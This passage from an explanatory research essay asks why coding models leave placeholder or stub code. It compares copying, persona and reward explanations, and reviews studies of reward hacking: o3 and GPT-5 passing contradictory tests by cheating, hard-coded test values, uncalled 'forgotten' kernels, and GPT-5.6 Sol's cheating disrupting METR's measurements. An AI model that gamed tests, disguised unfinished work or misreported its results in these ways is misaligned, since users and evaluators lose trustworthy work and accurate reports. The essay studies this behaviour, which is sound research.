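Here |v| is the length of the vector, m is the typical size of the activations, and c sets the strength of the push. If the model then shows more of the trait, the vector affects its behaviour. Marks and colleagues recount that Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to invent facts. Both prompts and further training could strengthen or weaken them.

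Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of four vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early copies could still steer the finished assistant, though the earliest ones pointed in a somewhat different direction from their final versions. The traits developed unevenly, and humour had barely emerged by the end. The early appearance of usable vectors fits the claim that post-training works with characters the model already has. But none of the four traits is laziness, and since the traits developed unevenly, a vector for careless work may not behave like the one for evil.

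A learned persona may also have little effect until post-training selects it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

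Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's activations more broadly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, to get 2.1 million of them. They picked the 1,000 that had increased most in the misaligned models, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm, and the rest include fiction, understatement and scathing reviews. None represents a lazy worker, but this is little evidence that GPT-4o lacks such a feature, because the search kept only features that made the model malicious and would have excluded one that merely made it leave functions empty.

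The nearest thing to a careless worker is the procrastinator role in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). They had three open models play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each, and compared the average activations for each role with those for the models' ordinary replies. The roles' activations differed mainly along a direction running from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was near the consultant's end. They call the direction from the average role to the default Assistant the "Assistant Axis".

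In Llama 3.3 70B, the procrastinator was among the five roles least like the Assistant. A repeat of the analysis with 240 traits placed "conscientious" among the five most like the Assistant in Gemma 2 27B and "disorganized" among the five least like it. These models represent something like the difference between careful and careless people, and their default character is on the careful side.

Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of several subjects. The models drifted away from the Assistant in conversations about users' emotional problems and about the nature of AI, but stayed within its normal range when helping with code. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis fairly well, and requests for well-defined tasks kept the model close to the Assistant. These results are some evidence against the idea that a coding assistant leaves stubs because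 it has drifted into another character. A stub in an ordinary coding chat would then have to come from the Assistant itself, perhaps because post-training had made stubs part of its character.

However, all of these measurements come from conversation. The procrastinator answered questions such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, but nobody checked whether it finished a program. When the team pushed Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant and told it to be a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. A test of the careless-worker view would need to measure whether Alex Carter leaves more TODOs than the Assistant.

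*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. Its data includes a test that contrasts conscientiousness with being disorganised, careless and indifferent to responsibility. But the test consists of yes-or-no questions about attitudes, and a model could praise thoroughness and still leave half the code unwritten.

### When a stub needs no character

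The persona view can explain almost any behaviour after the event. It can attribute a finished function to a diligent worker, a TODO to a hurried one, and a refusal to a cautious one. Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their model. They discuss some "complicating evidence" that seems to count against it, such as a model that is good at mathematics but states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They explain that a writer can make a character say something false simply because the writer doesn't know better. Similarly, a model could be simulating a diligent programmer and still leave a stub because it can't write the function. That is reasonable, but if we attribute successes to the character and failures to the writer's limits, no single answer can count against the view.

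Contradictions raise a similar problem. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of how the Assistant behaves. A reply with an empty function and a claim that the solution is complete might have a similar cause. If so, the false claim would not be a sign of a dishonest character.

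They also describe replies in which the Assistant seems to be absent. Given a message that contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued what looked like the middle of a Python script. They conclude that the model was no longer simulating the Assistant and was just writing a likely continuation. A message full of half-written code could have the same effect, and any TODO that followed would be copied text rather than the work of a simulated worker.

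Finally, a character's appearance could depend on what training rewarded. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas to get a better score. In their example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to pick whichever character a given user finds engaging, even if none of the characters is trying to keep users engaged. A model trained with weak tests could similarly learn to play a careless programmer whenever a stub would pass. Its unfinished work might look very human, even though the model played that character because doing so had been rewarded.

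## The view that shortcuts are learned from reward

According to the reward view, models take shortcuts because shortcuts scored well in training. This could happen without the model having a careless character or copying unfinished files. A grader scores an answer regardless of where the model learned to write it, so training could make a shortcut common even if people had almost never taken it.

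### How a score spreads a shortcut

In a widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to the same request. The grader scores them, and the training procedure compares each score with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (score − average score of the group)
            / standard deviation of the group's scores
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

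Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard programming request. Seven crash and score 0, while the eighth is a stub that returns a fixed value, happens to pass the tests, and scores 1. The stub's advantage is about 2.65. If the request is easier and four of the other answers work, all five passing answers have an advantage of about 0.77, including the stub. So training reinforces the stub more than three times as strongly when the model can't do the task. Even in the easier case, training doesn't favor the working functions over the stub, because they all get the same score.

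*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast programs for graphics chips, reports that an early, smaller model often reused the reference program instead of writing its own. According to the team, these answers were probably the only ones with a positive score, so training strengthened them disproportionately. The team switched to a more capable model.

Repeated rewards can turn a rare answer into the usual one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of training doubles the odds of a stub relative to answers that fail. Stubs that start as 1% of answers will make up about 91% after ten rounds. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the model copied the original 1% from people.

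### Which gaps a grader rewards

The table below gives the expected reward for three answers to a programming request. Each grader gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is the chance that the grader accepts the answer. The numbers are invented, and the row for full work assumes that the model can do the task.

| Answer | Hidden tests | Hurried human rater | Careful reviewer |
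|---|---|---|---|
| Full work | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Visible TODO over an empty body | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Code that only looks finished | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Graders make mistakes, so full work doesn't always score 1. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of such errors, notes that in practice automatic graders accept some incorrect solutions and reject some correct ones.

The tests in this example check what the function returns, so an empty body fails but a fixed value may pass. The hurried rater is more likely to miss the fixed value than a TODO. The careful reviewer reads the code and rejects the fixed value, but sometimes accepts a TODO that explains what is missing.

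But the model can't always do the task. If an honest attempt works with probability q and otherwise scores 0, its expected reward under the hidden tests is 0.9 × q. Code that only looks finished scores 0.3, so it beats an honest attempt when q is below one third. Under the careful reviewer, a visible TODO beats an honest attempt when q is below about 21%, and it always beats code that only looks finished. Training with a good grader could therefore lead a model to leave TODOs on tasks it would probably fail, which many users would prefer to a convincing fake.

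The reward view is therefore best at explaining disguised gaps. Tests that check behaviour give a model no reason to leave an empty function under a TODO comment. If training by reward produced that habit, some grader must have tolerated it. (Some developers also subtract points for length, which is a separate reason for short answers.)

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this older model sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution. When it did, it often added a comment saying that the code was a special case for a particular test. It may have added these comments because tests do not penalise them, so a hard-coded value scores the same whether or not the model labels it as a workaround.

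Models that write kernels (small programs for graphics chips) provide clear examples of disguised gaps. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier model, AutoTriton, whose grader rewarded only code with the marker that declares a kernel. The model still sometimes wrote a kernel that the rest of the program never called. On one part of a standard benchmark, about 10% of the released model's answers were hacks. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists the same fault, under the name "forgotten kernel", among six kinds of hack that its team saw. These uncalled kernels closely resemble stubs because they look like the requested work but contribute nothing to the result.

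Models can also learn to do only the easy part of a job. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization", and their example is a program that speeds up a simple sum but leaves the slow calculations unchanged. On another part of the benchmark, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. Some of that difference must be because large speedups are harder to achieve.

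The best example of visible under-work comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they train its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward after noticing this, and they say that editing rates fall steeply if it isn't corrected.

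A clarifying question is different from a TODO comment and is often the right response. But a grader that penalises bad code but not missing code could encourage models to leave functions empty in the same way.

### How often released models cheat

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured shortcuts in models developed by other organisations. Its paper *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

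METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function. It adds that those tasks may also be harder, and that the software for running the model was different. It warns that all its counts may be significantly too low.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of this. METR asked o3 whether one of its own cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. In another task, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR told it in the prompt that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, although METR concedes that the scenario probably still looked contrived.

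METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays them more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models do. This counts against the copying view, since the model often did something that people given the same tasks almost never did. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, counted shortcuts without judging each run. They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a test might expect 3 where the description implies 2. A program that follows the description then fails, so any program that passes must have taken a shortcut.

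They did this for 349 bug fixes in real projects, taken from SWE-bench, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. Each task has a "one-off" version, in which one expected answer is wrong, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests demand incompatible results. In the main experiments, they instructed the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of the shorter problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 cheated on about half of the conflicting bug fixes.

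Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the conflicting version of the shorter problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under each of two looser prompts. The strictest prompt reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. One of the looser prompts told the model to pass all the tests, so a model that did so could have been trying to obey a contradictory order, but the other asked only for a function that followed the specification.

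METR found almost no effect when it told o3 not to cheat in one of its tasks. The tasks differ in many ways, but Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt may have worked better because it gave the model the alternative of stopping to explain the problem. They also tried ending a run as soon as the model flagged a faulty task. This reduced cheating on the conflicting bug fixes from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

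Such large effects are hard to explain if reward simply taught these models to cheat whenever they can. Reward could still explain them if models learned the goal of passing tests in requests that resemble their training tasks, and a stricter prompt weakens that resemblance. That is plausible, but it makes the reward view depend on context almost as much as the copying view does.

By the following year, cheating was interfering with METR's main measurement. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this with more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on what it did with the cheating attempts:

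| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though its post gives no percentage. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

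Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. This fits the arithmetic above, in which shortcuts are worth most when honest work is likely to fail. But METR counts as cheating only exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. An honest TODO or a half-finished section is neither, so these figures don't measure how often models leave placeholder work.

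### Shortcut rates during training

To find out when models begin taking shortcuts, researchers have to track the behavior during training, because measurements of finished models can't show this. Ideally, they would change only the grader while doing so.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with puzzles about trains. The model is given several trains, some travelling east and some west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A shortcut is to list each train's direction instead ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west"). This gets every example right without finding a rule, much like a function that returns only the values its tests expect.

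Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The weak grader checked only whether an answer gave the right direction for each train. The strict grader renamed the trains first, which makes a list of trains useless but doesn't affect a real rule. The researchers recorded both scores, out of 10, throughout the two runs.

In the run with the weak grader, the weak and strict scores rose together until about step 250. The weak score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. Since the runs differed only in the grader, this is strong evidence that a weak grader can produce a disguised shortcut.

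Among finished models, Olmo-3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, took 13. Harder puzzles also led to more shortcuts. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half.

By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest this is because a model may need to understand a large project before it can take a shortcut. None of their tasks can be completed honestly, so they don't test whether models cheat more as the chance of honest success falls.

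Helff and colleagues say that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic graders. They found no shortcuts in models without this training, but they also found none in two of the Olmo models that had received it. Their controlled experiment shows that a weak grader can be enough to cause shortcuts, but it used only one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that a weak grader is usually enough.

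Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested more models. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but they could also tamper with the files that defined and checked the puzzle. Training rewarded passing the check, and the researchers separately measured whether the arithmetic was right. Of eight models trained directly by reward, only two learned to cheat, and one of these ended up cheating about 60% of the time. The other six got better at the real task.

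Most of the models that had resisted cheating could still learn it. Khalifa and colleagues first trained the resistant models on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. The models' cheating rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one reached a rate of over 96% in the final test. The effect of a weak grader therefore varied widely between models and depended heavily on their earlier training.

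Liu and colleagues' curves for kernels show the same kind of separation for work that is correct but trivial. The share of programs at least as fast as the reference rose steadily during training, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. Beyond that point, more training made the model better at producing acceptable programs but not at the harder task of producing clearly faster ones.

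Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on *ImpossibleBench* before and after training it on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, but only slightly on the impossible bug fixes. They also trained versions that had previously learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These versions also learned to cheat on coding tasks, but they cheated less than the original model on a set of unrelated text tasks.

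### When the training is a guess

METR could not see how OpenAI had trained o3. In a footnote to its 2025 post, METR notes that a model gets no reward for its score on METR's tests. It treats cheating there as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training and kept doing it on the tests. In some runs, o3 tried to read the answers to a set of problems when none were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour.

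This reasoning is circular if the only evidence that a grader rewarded cheating is that the model cheats. Helff and colleagues' comparison of finished models has a milder version of this problem, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The same behaviour could also come from imitating examples of cheating, or from treating an odd test as a game.

Anthropic attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and its automated checks found special-casing in the training transcripts. The model usually did this after several failed attempts at a general solution. Cursor reports that training Composer 2.5 on a very large number of artificial tasks, graded by tests, led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more skilled. According to Khursheed and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning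 exposes reward hacking in coding tasks much better than watching its actions alone.

These reports make it hard to dismiss the reward view as a guess about secret training. But they don't give rates of the behaviour before and after training, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is due to reward. The open experiments do measure such changes, but none of them counts TODO comments, and they use much smaller models and graders that the researchers knew to be weak.

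A developer could fill this gap by giving the same ordinary requests to copies of a model saved at different stages of training, then counting empty functions under TODO comments separately from disguised stubs. If a test-based grader is the cause, disguised stubs should become more common as training continues, and TODOs should become rarer. If both become more common, the tests are probably not the whole explanation.

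## Does changing the context change how often placeholders appear?

One way to compare the three views is to keep the model, the task and the tests the same and change only the text around the request. If a model copies placeholders, it should leave more of them when that text looks like a document that contains them. StarCoder seemed to do this until its developers added a file name and a comment to the prompt. If a model imitates a careless worker, it should also leave more placeholders when the text shows signs of a careless author. If it learned shortcuts from reward, both of these changes should affect it less, and signs of how somebody will check the work should affect it more.

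| What changes in the prompt | Copying view | Persona view | Reward view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby code has the same kind of gap | More gaps | More gaps | Little change |
| Nearby code is careless in unrelated ways | Small increase at most | More gaps | Little change |
| The request mentions hidden tests | Little change | Little change | Fewer visible gaps |

None of these predictions is strict. Careless files may also contain more stubs, so a model that only copies could leave more placeholders when it sees unrelated carelessness. A model trained by reward could have learned that messy projects tend to have weak tests, and so treat mess as a sign of weak checking. The size and pattern of the effects therefore matter more than whether context has any effect.

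Few experiments have counted placeholders. Most count bugs or security holes instead, so they test the more general idea that a model's work takes on the faults of the text around it.

### The word "TODO" in a prompt

The experiment closest to the question is the one for which OBrien and colleagues collected their TODO comments. They chose 380 comments, each from a function that also had a written description, and asked GitHub Copilot to write the function again inside a copy of the original file. They did this with three different prompts. Their own illustration is a function that divides two numbers:

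```python
# Prompt 1: the description only
def divide(num1, num2):
    '''Divides two numbers'''

# Prompt 2: the TODO comment added
def divide(num1, num2):
    '''TODO: check divide by zero

    Divides two numbers'''

# Prompt 3: the same comment without the word "TODO"
def divide(num1, num2):
    '''check divide by zero

    Divides two numbers'''
```

In this example, Copilot divided without any check after the first two prompts and added the check after the third. The researchers read all 1,140 results and judged whether each one had the flaw that the original programmer had admitted to. This table compares the first two prompts:

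| | Clean with the TODO | Flawed with the TODO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean without the TODO | 53 | 29 | 82 |
| Flawed without the TODO | 13 | 285 | 298 |
| Total | 66 | 314 | 380 |

Without the TODO comment, 298 of Copilot's 380 functions had the flaw and 82 did not. Adding the comment brought the flaw back in 29 of those 82 (about 35%) and removed it from 13 of the other 298. The number of flawed functions therefore rose only from 298 to 314, or from 78% to 83%. In their first finding, OBrien and colleagues report the 35% as a share of all 380 comments, which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

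The researchers used only Copilot's first suggestion for each prompt. Copilot can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these 42 changes were probably due to chance. But chance should produce about the same number of changes in each direction. If the comment had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 13 would occur only about 2% of the time. So the comment probably did have an effect, though a small one.

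The second and third prompts make a better comparison because they differ only in the word "TODO". Copilot wrote about 99 clean functions without the word and 66 with it. Mentioning the missing feature seems to have helped, since the description alone led to 82 clean functions, but adding "TODO" more than cancelled the benefit. A later paper, *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), also found that comments help models write code because of their content, and specifically because that content is correct.

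For the second prompt, the researchers asked whether the function contained the flaw, and for the third, whether it fixed the flaw. A function that left out the relevant part might count as clean for the second prompt but flawed for the third. That would make the TODO prompt look better than it was, so the difference in questions can't explain the result. A bigger concern is that the people judging the functions knew which prompt had produced each one.

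OBrien and colleagues' explanation of the effect matches the copying view. In Copilot's training data, code near a comment like "TODO: parallel executor" usually lacks a parallel executor, so Copilot wrote code without one. When they removed the word "TODO", Copilot included a parallel executor.

Another explanation doesn't involve copying. "TODO" normally means that somebody will do the work later, so a human programmer who found "TODO: check divide by zero" in a function's description might also conclude that the check was not part of the current task. On this reading, Copilot interpreted the comment correctly, but the researchers wanted something else. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since both depend on how people use "TODO".

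Most of the flaws were not placeholders either. They included missing documentation and parameters that the function never used. But in one case Copilot wrote a new TODO comment about whether the code should copy "the alphabet and gap character". The prompt contained no TODO, because this was a test of the third kind. OBrien and colleagues attribute the comment to similar code in the training data. However, Copilot was working inside a copy of the original file, so other comments there could also have led it to write the TODO. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

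Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model at the time, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a coding agent from 2025 or 2026.

### Writing for a program instead of a person

In 2023, Aider tested GPT-4 Turbo on 89 tasks like the cookie example and counted the placeholders. In Aider's usual format, the model writes the lines to find and then the lines to replace them with. Using this format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left "lazy" comments in place of code in 12 of the 89.

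Aider then asked the model for the same edits as a *unified diff*, a format programming tools use to show changes to a file. It marks lines to remove with a minus sign and lines to add with a plus sign. The score rose to 61%, and the model left lazy comments in only four tasks. An older version of GPT-4 improved from 26% to 59%, even though 28% of the files were too long for it to read.

Aider's author suggests that a diff makes the model behave as if it were writing data for a program rather than talking to a person. A person can follow an informal note about where to paste the old code, but the program that applies a diff can't. This fits the copying view well, because people rarely write diffs by hand. A tool compares two versions of a file and prints every line that differs, so the training text should contain very few diffs that replace code with a comment describing it.

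The rival explanation is that diffs are easier for the model to get right. A task counts as passed only if the edited file is valid Python and passes Aider's size check, so a clumsy edit can fail even if the model wrote all the code. This seems to matter a lot. The model passed about 36 more tasks with diffs, but the number of tasks with lazy comments fell by only eight. Even if all eight became passes, they would account for less than a quarter of the improvement. Most of the rest must have come from cleaner edits or fewer unmarked gaps in the code.

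Aider's other tests also show that results depend heavily on how its software applies edits. The software normally tolerates small errors in a diff, such as a missing blank line. Turning this tolerance off increased editing errors ninefold on a different set of exercises. The drop from 12 lazy comments to four is therefore better evidence about placeholders than the rise in the score, but the numbers are small.

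The reward view can also explain the drop. A format that a program will read is a cue about the type of document, but it also suggests that a machine will reject an incomplete answer. Aider's experiment changed both cues at once, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. The strict prompt that reduced cheating in Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks can't either, because it changed what the model was allowed to do, not how the tests checked its work.

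Aider also tried prompts that were popular among users at the time, which said that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. These prompts made the scores worse in both formats. Aider tried prompts about being tireless and diligent too, and reports that diffs did much better, though it doesn't give separate scores for those prompts. This is some evidence against the persona view, because describing a diligent worker is the most obvious way to get a model to act like one. But a model may not adopt a character just because a prompt describes it, especially if post-training has already given it a strong default character.

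Results from later versions of GPT-4 Turbo show that the format was only one factor. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version that it said was intended to reduce laziness. According to Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, it did better than the November version in the search-and-replace format but worse with diffs. In April, Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reported that the next version scored 34%, the lowest of any GPT-4 Turbo model. The November version had scored 61% at its best. Since the tasks were the same, differences between the models must have had a large effect, and the January result suggests that a format may help one version less than it helped the previous one.

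### The winter break hypothesis

The persona view had its most public test in December 2023, when many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some suggested that it had learned from people to slow down before the holidays. Developers often put the current date in the instructions a model receives before a conversation, so if this explanation is right, changing the date alone should affect the model's work.

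Rob Lynch, a developer, repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task, with instructions that said it was either May or December. Willison reproduces Lynch's results on his blog. Lynch collected 477 answers for each month. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% shorter (the post doesn't give the unit). In a t-test, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was less than one in four million.

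Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected to the use of a t-test, which assumes normally distributed data (a bell-shaped curve). The lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow that pattern (van der Watt, 2023, *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*). Arawjo used a test suited to data that isn't normally distributed and found no significant difference.

The objection that the data aren't bell-shaped is less serious than a failed replication would be. With 477 answers in each group, a t-test usually works well on such data unless a few answers are extremely long or short. How much a failed replication matters depends on its sample size, and van der Watt doesn't say whether Arawjo generated new answers or reanalysed Lynch's. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630, so a replication would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a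 difference of 212.

Even a real difference between May and December would not have shown that the winter holidays caused it. Lynch compared only those two months, and almost any change to a prompt can slightly alter the length of the answers. If June had differed from May by as much as December did, the holidays would not explain the difference. The hypothesis also predicts shorter answers in August, when many Europeans are on vacation.

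Length is also a poor measure of placeholder work. An answer can be 5% shorter because it has fewer comments or a shorter introduction. Replacing a function with `pass` would usually shorten it by far more, so a few stubs among many complete answers could also produce the same average. Lynch's figures don't separate these cases.

A simpler possible explanation for the timing of the complaints is that GPT-4 Turbo, which Aider found so lazy, was only about a month old. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* calls the winter break hypothesis "not proven" and notes that the abilities of earlier OpenAI models had also changed over three months, perhaps because of routine fine-tuning. OpenAI said that the laziness wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix.

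### Faulty code in the context

Researchers have much better evidence that models pick up faults from nearby code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper in which OpenAI introduced Codex, reports that Codex wrote more bugs when the prompt contained buggy code, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The copying view predicts this, because bugs tend to occur together in real files. But OpenAI's researchers also considered the objection that buggy code might just confuse the model, which would lead to more mistakes of every kind. Copying should instead produce mistakes that fit the surrounding code.

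Another early experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four small models the first part of a program and asked them to finish it. The models succeeded 41% to 55% of the time when that part was sound, but at most 3.1% of the time when it contained a potential bug. They did better than that when given no code at all (3.9% to 9.3%). However, a correct answer had to work around the existing bug, so a model could fail without copying anything.

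Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Comment Traps* by putting the faulty code in a comment. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores. A new function can therefore be correct whatever the comment contains.

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 Python files with a known fault, removed the faulty lines and asked Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. They repeated the test with the faulty lines restored as a comment, at 11 positions near the gap. Both tools used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models. An automatic scanner checked whether the original fault had returned.

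When the context contained faulty commented-out code, the fault appeared more often in every case. Averaged over the positions, the number of faulty answers rose by 21% to 25%, depending on the tool and model. Harmless commented-out code of the same length led to fewer faults, so the presence of commented-out code alone can't explain the increase. With the second half of the faulty code removed, the increase was still 10% to 32%, which means that the tools could complete a familiar pattern from its beginning rather than only repeat the comment word for word.

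Labels had little effect. Huang and colleagues put a `<Vulnerable>` tag at both ends of the commented-out code, and the tools still produced more faults than they did without it. An explicit instruction not to refer to the commented-out code worked better. This table shows the number of faulty answers out of 1,000 when the comment was one line below the gap:

| Tool and model | No comment | Faulty comment | Faulty comment and instruction |
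|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the instruction is insufficient because it reduced the number of faults by at most 22%. That percentage understates how well the instruction worked, because most of the faults would have occurred without the comment. With GPT-4o, the instruction removed more than half of the increase caused by the comment in Copilot and all of it in Cursor. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it removed less than a third in either tool.

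The same model also behaved differently in the two tools. In Copilot, a comment below the gap had a much larger effect than one above it, but in Cursor it didn't. Each tool determines how the file is presented to the model, so part of any "context effect" comes from the software around the model.

### Current coding agents

In the best modern test, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code. The agents ran on much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and could explore the project and test their own work.

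In each of the 96 tasks in the first part, the agents had to add a new web application to a project that already contained others, which were unrelated and not needed for the task. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing applications reduced the share of new applications that were correct and secure by only 3.4% on average, while secure ones increased it.

The second part used real C and C++ projects. In these languages, a missing check can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Sun and colleagues removed code where such a mistake had once occurred and asked the agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was either safe or unsafe. Across 20 pairs of tasks, the share of secure answers was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was unsafe. Every agent did worse, including those based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the team tested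 only in this part.

The difference between the two parts suggests that the agents were using existing code as a template. In the C projects, they had to write code much like the code nearby, and they copied its faults along with its structure. The other web applications were less useful as a guide. The agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer when warned about security, but they still copied some despite the warnings, and they copied some without either instruction.

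Following a project's existing conventions is usually good practice, and an agent that ignored them would annoy its users. So post-training may have encouraged this behaviour, for example by rewarding changes that fit in with the rest of a project. The experiment shows that today's agents copy from their context, but not whether they learned to do so from predicting text, from example answers or from reward.

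When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their unsafe code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. When asked to review the code for bugs, they identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, which suggests that they often knew enough to avoid the mistake. But the researchers asked only about code already known to be unsafe, so the 69.9% figure doesn't measure how often the agents would have raised a false alarm about safe code. The agents' explanations may also be plausible guesses rather than the real causes of their choices.

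If agents treat stubs the same way, they should leave more of them in a project that is already full of empty functions. For example, if nine request handlers in a file contain only `pass`, an agent adding a tenth might take that as the local convention. That result would support the copying view, but the agent would be copying from the user's files rather than from the training data.

### Careless code of an unrelated kind

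These results could also fit the persona view, since insecure code might lead a model to imitate a careless programmer. To distinguish this from copying, researchers have to make the surrounding code careless without giving the model a template for the task.

In their web tasks, Sun and colleagues used neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application. These flaws had only a small effect on the new application's security. A careless programmer would presumably make other kinds of mistakes too, so the small effect counts against the persona view. It is not strong evidence, because even the relevant flaws had only a modest average effect in these tasks.

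In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested the effect of untidy code more directly. They work for SonarSource, which sells software for finding problems in code. They made six pairs of projects that behaved identically but differed in tidiness, either by making a clean project messy or by cleaning up a messy one. The messy versions had long, tangled functions, duplicated code and unused code. In one pair, SonarSource's software found 0.73 problems per thousand lines in the clean version and 20.66 in the messy one.

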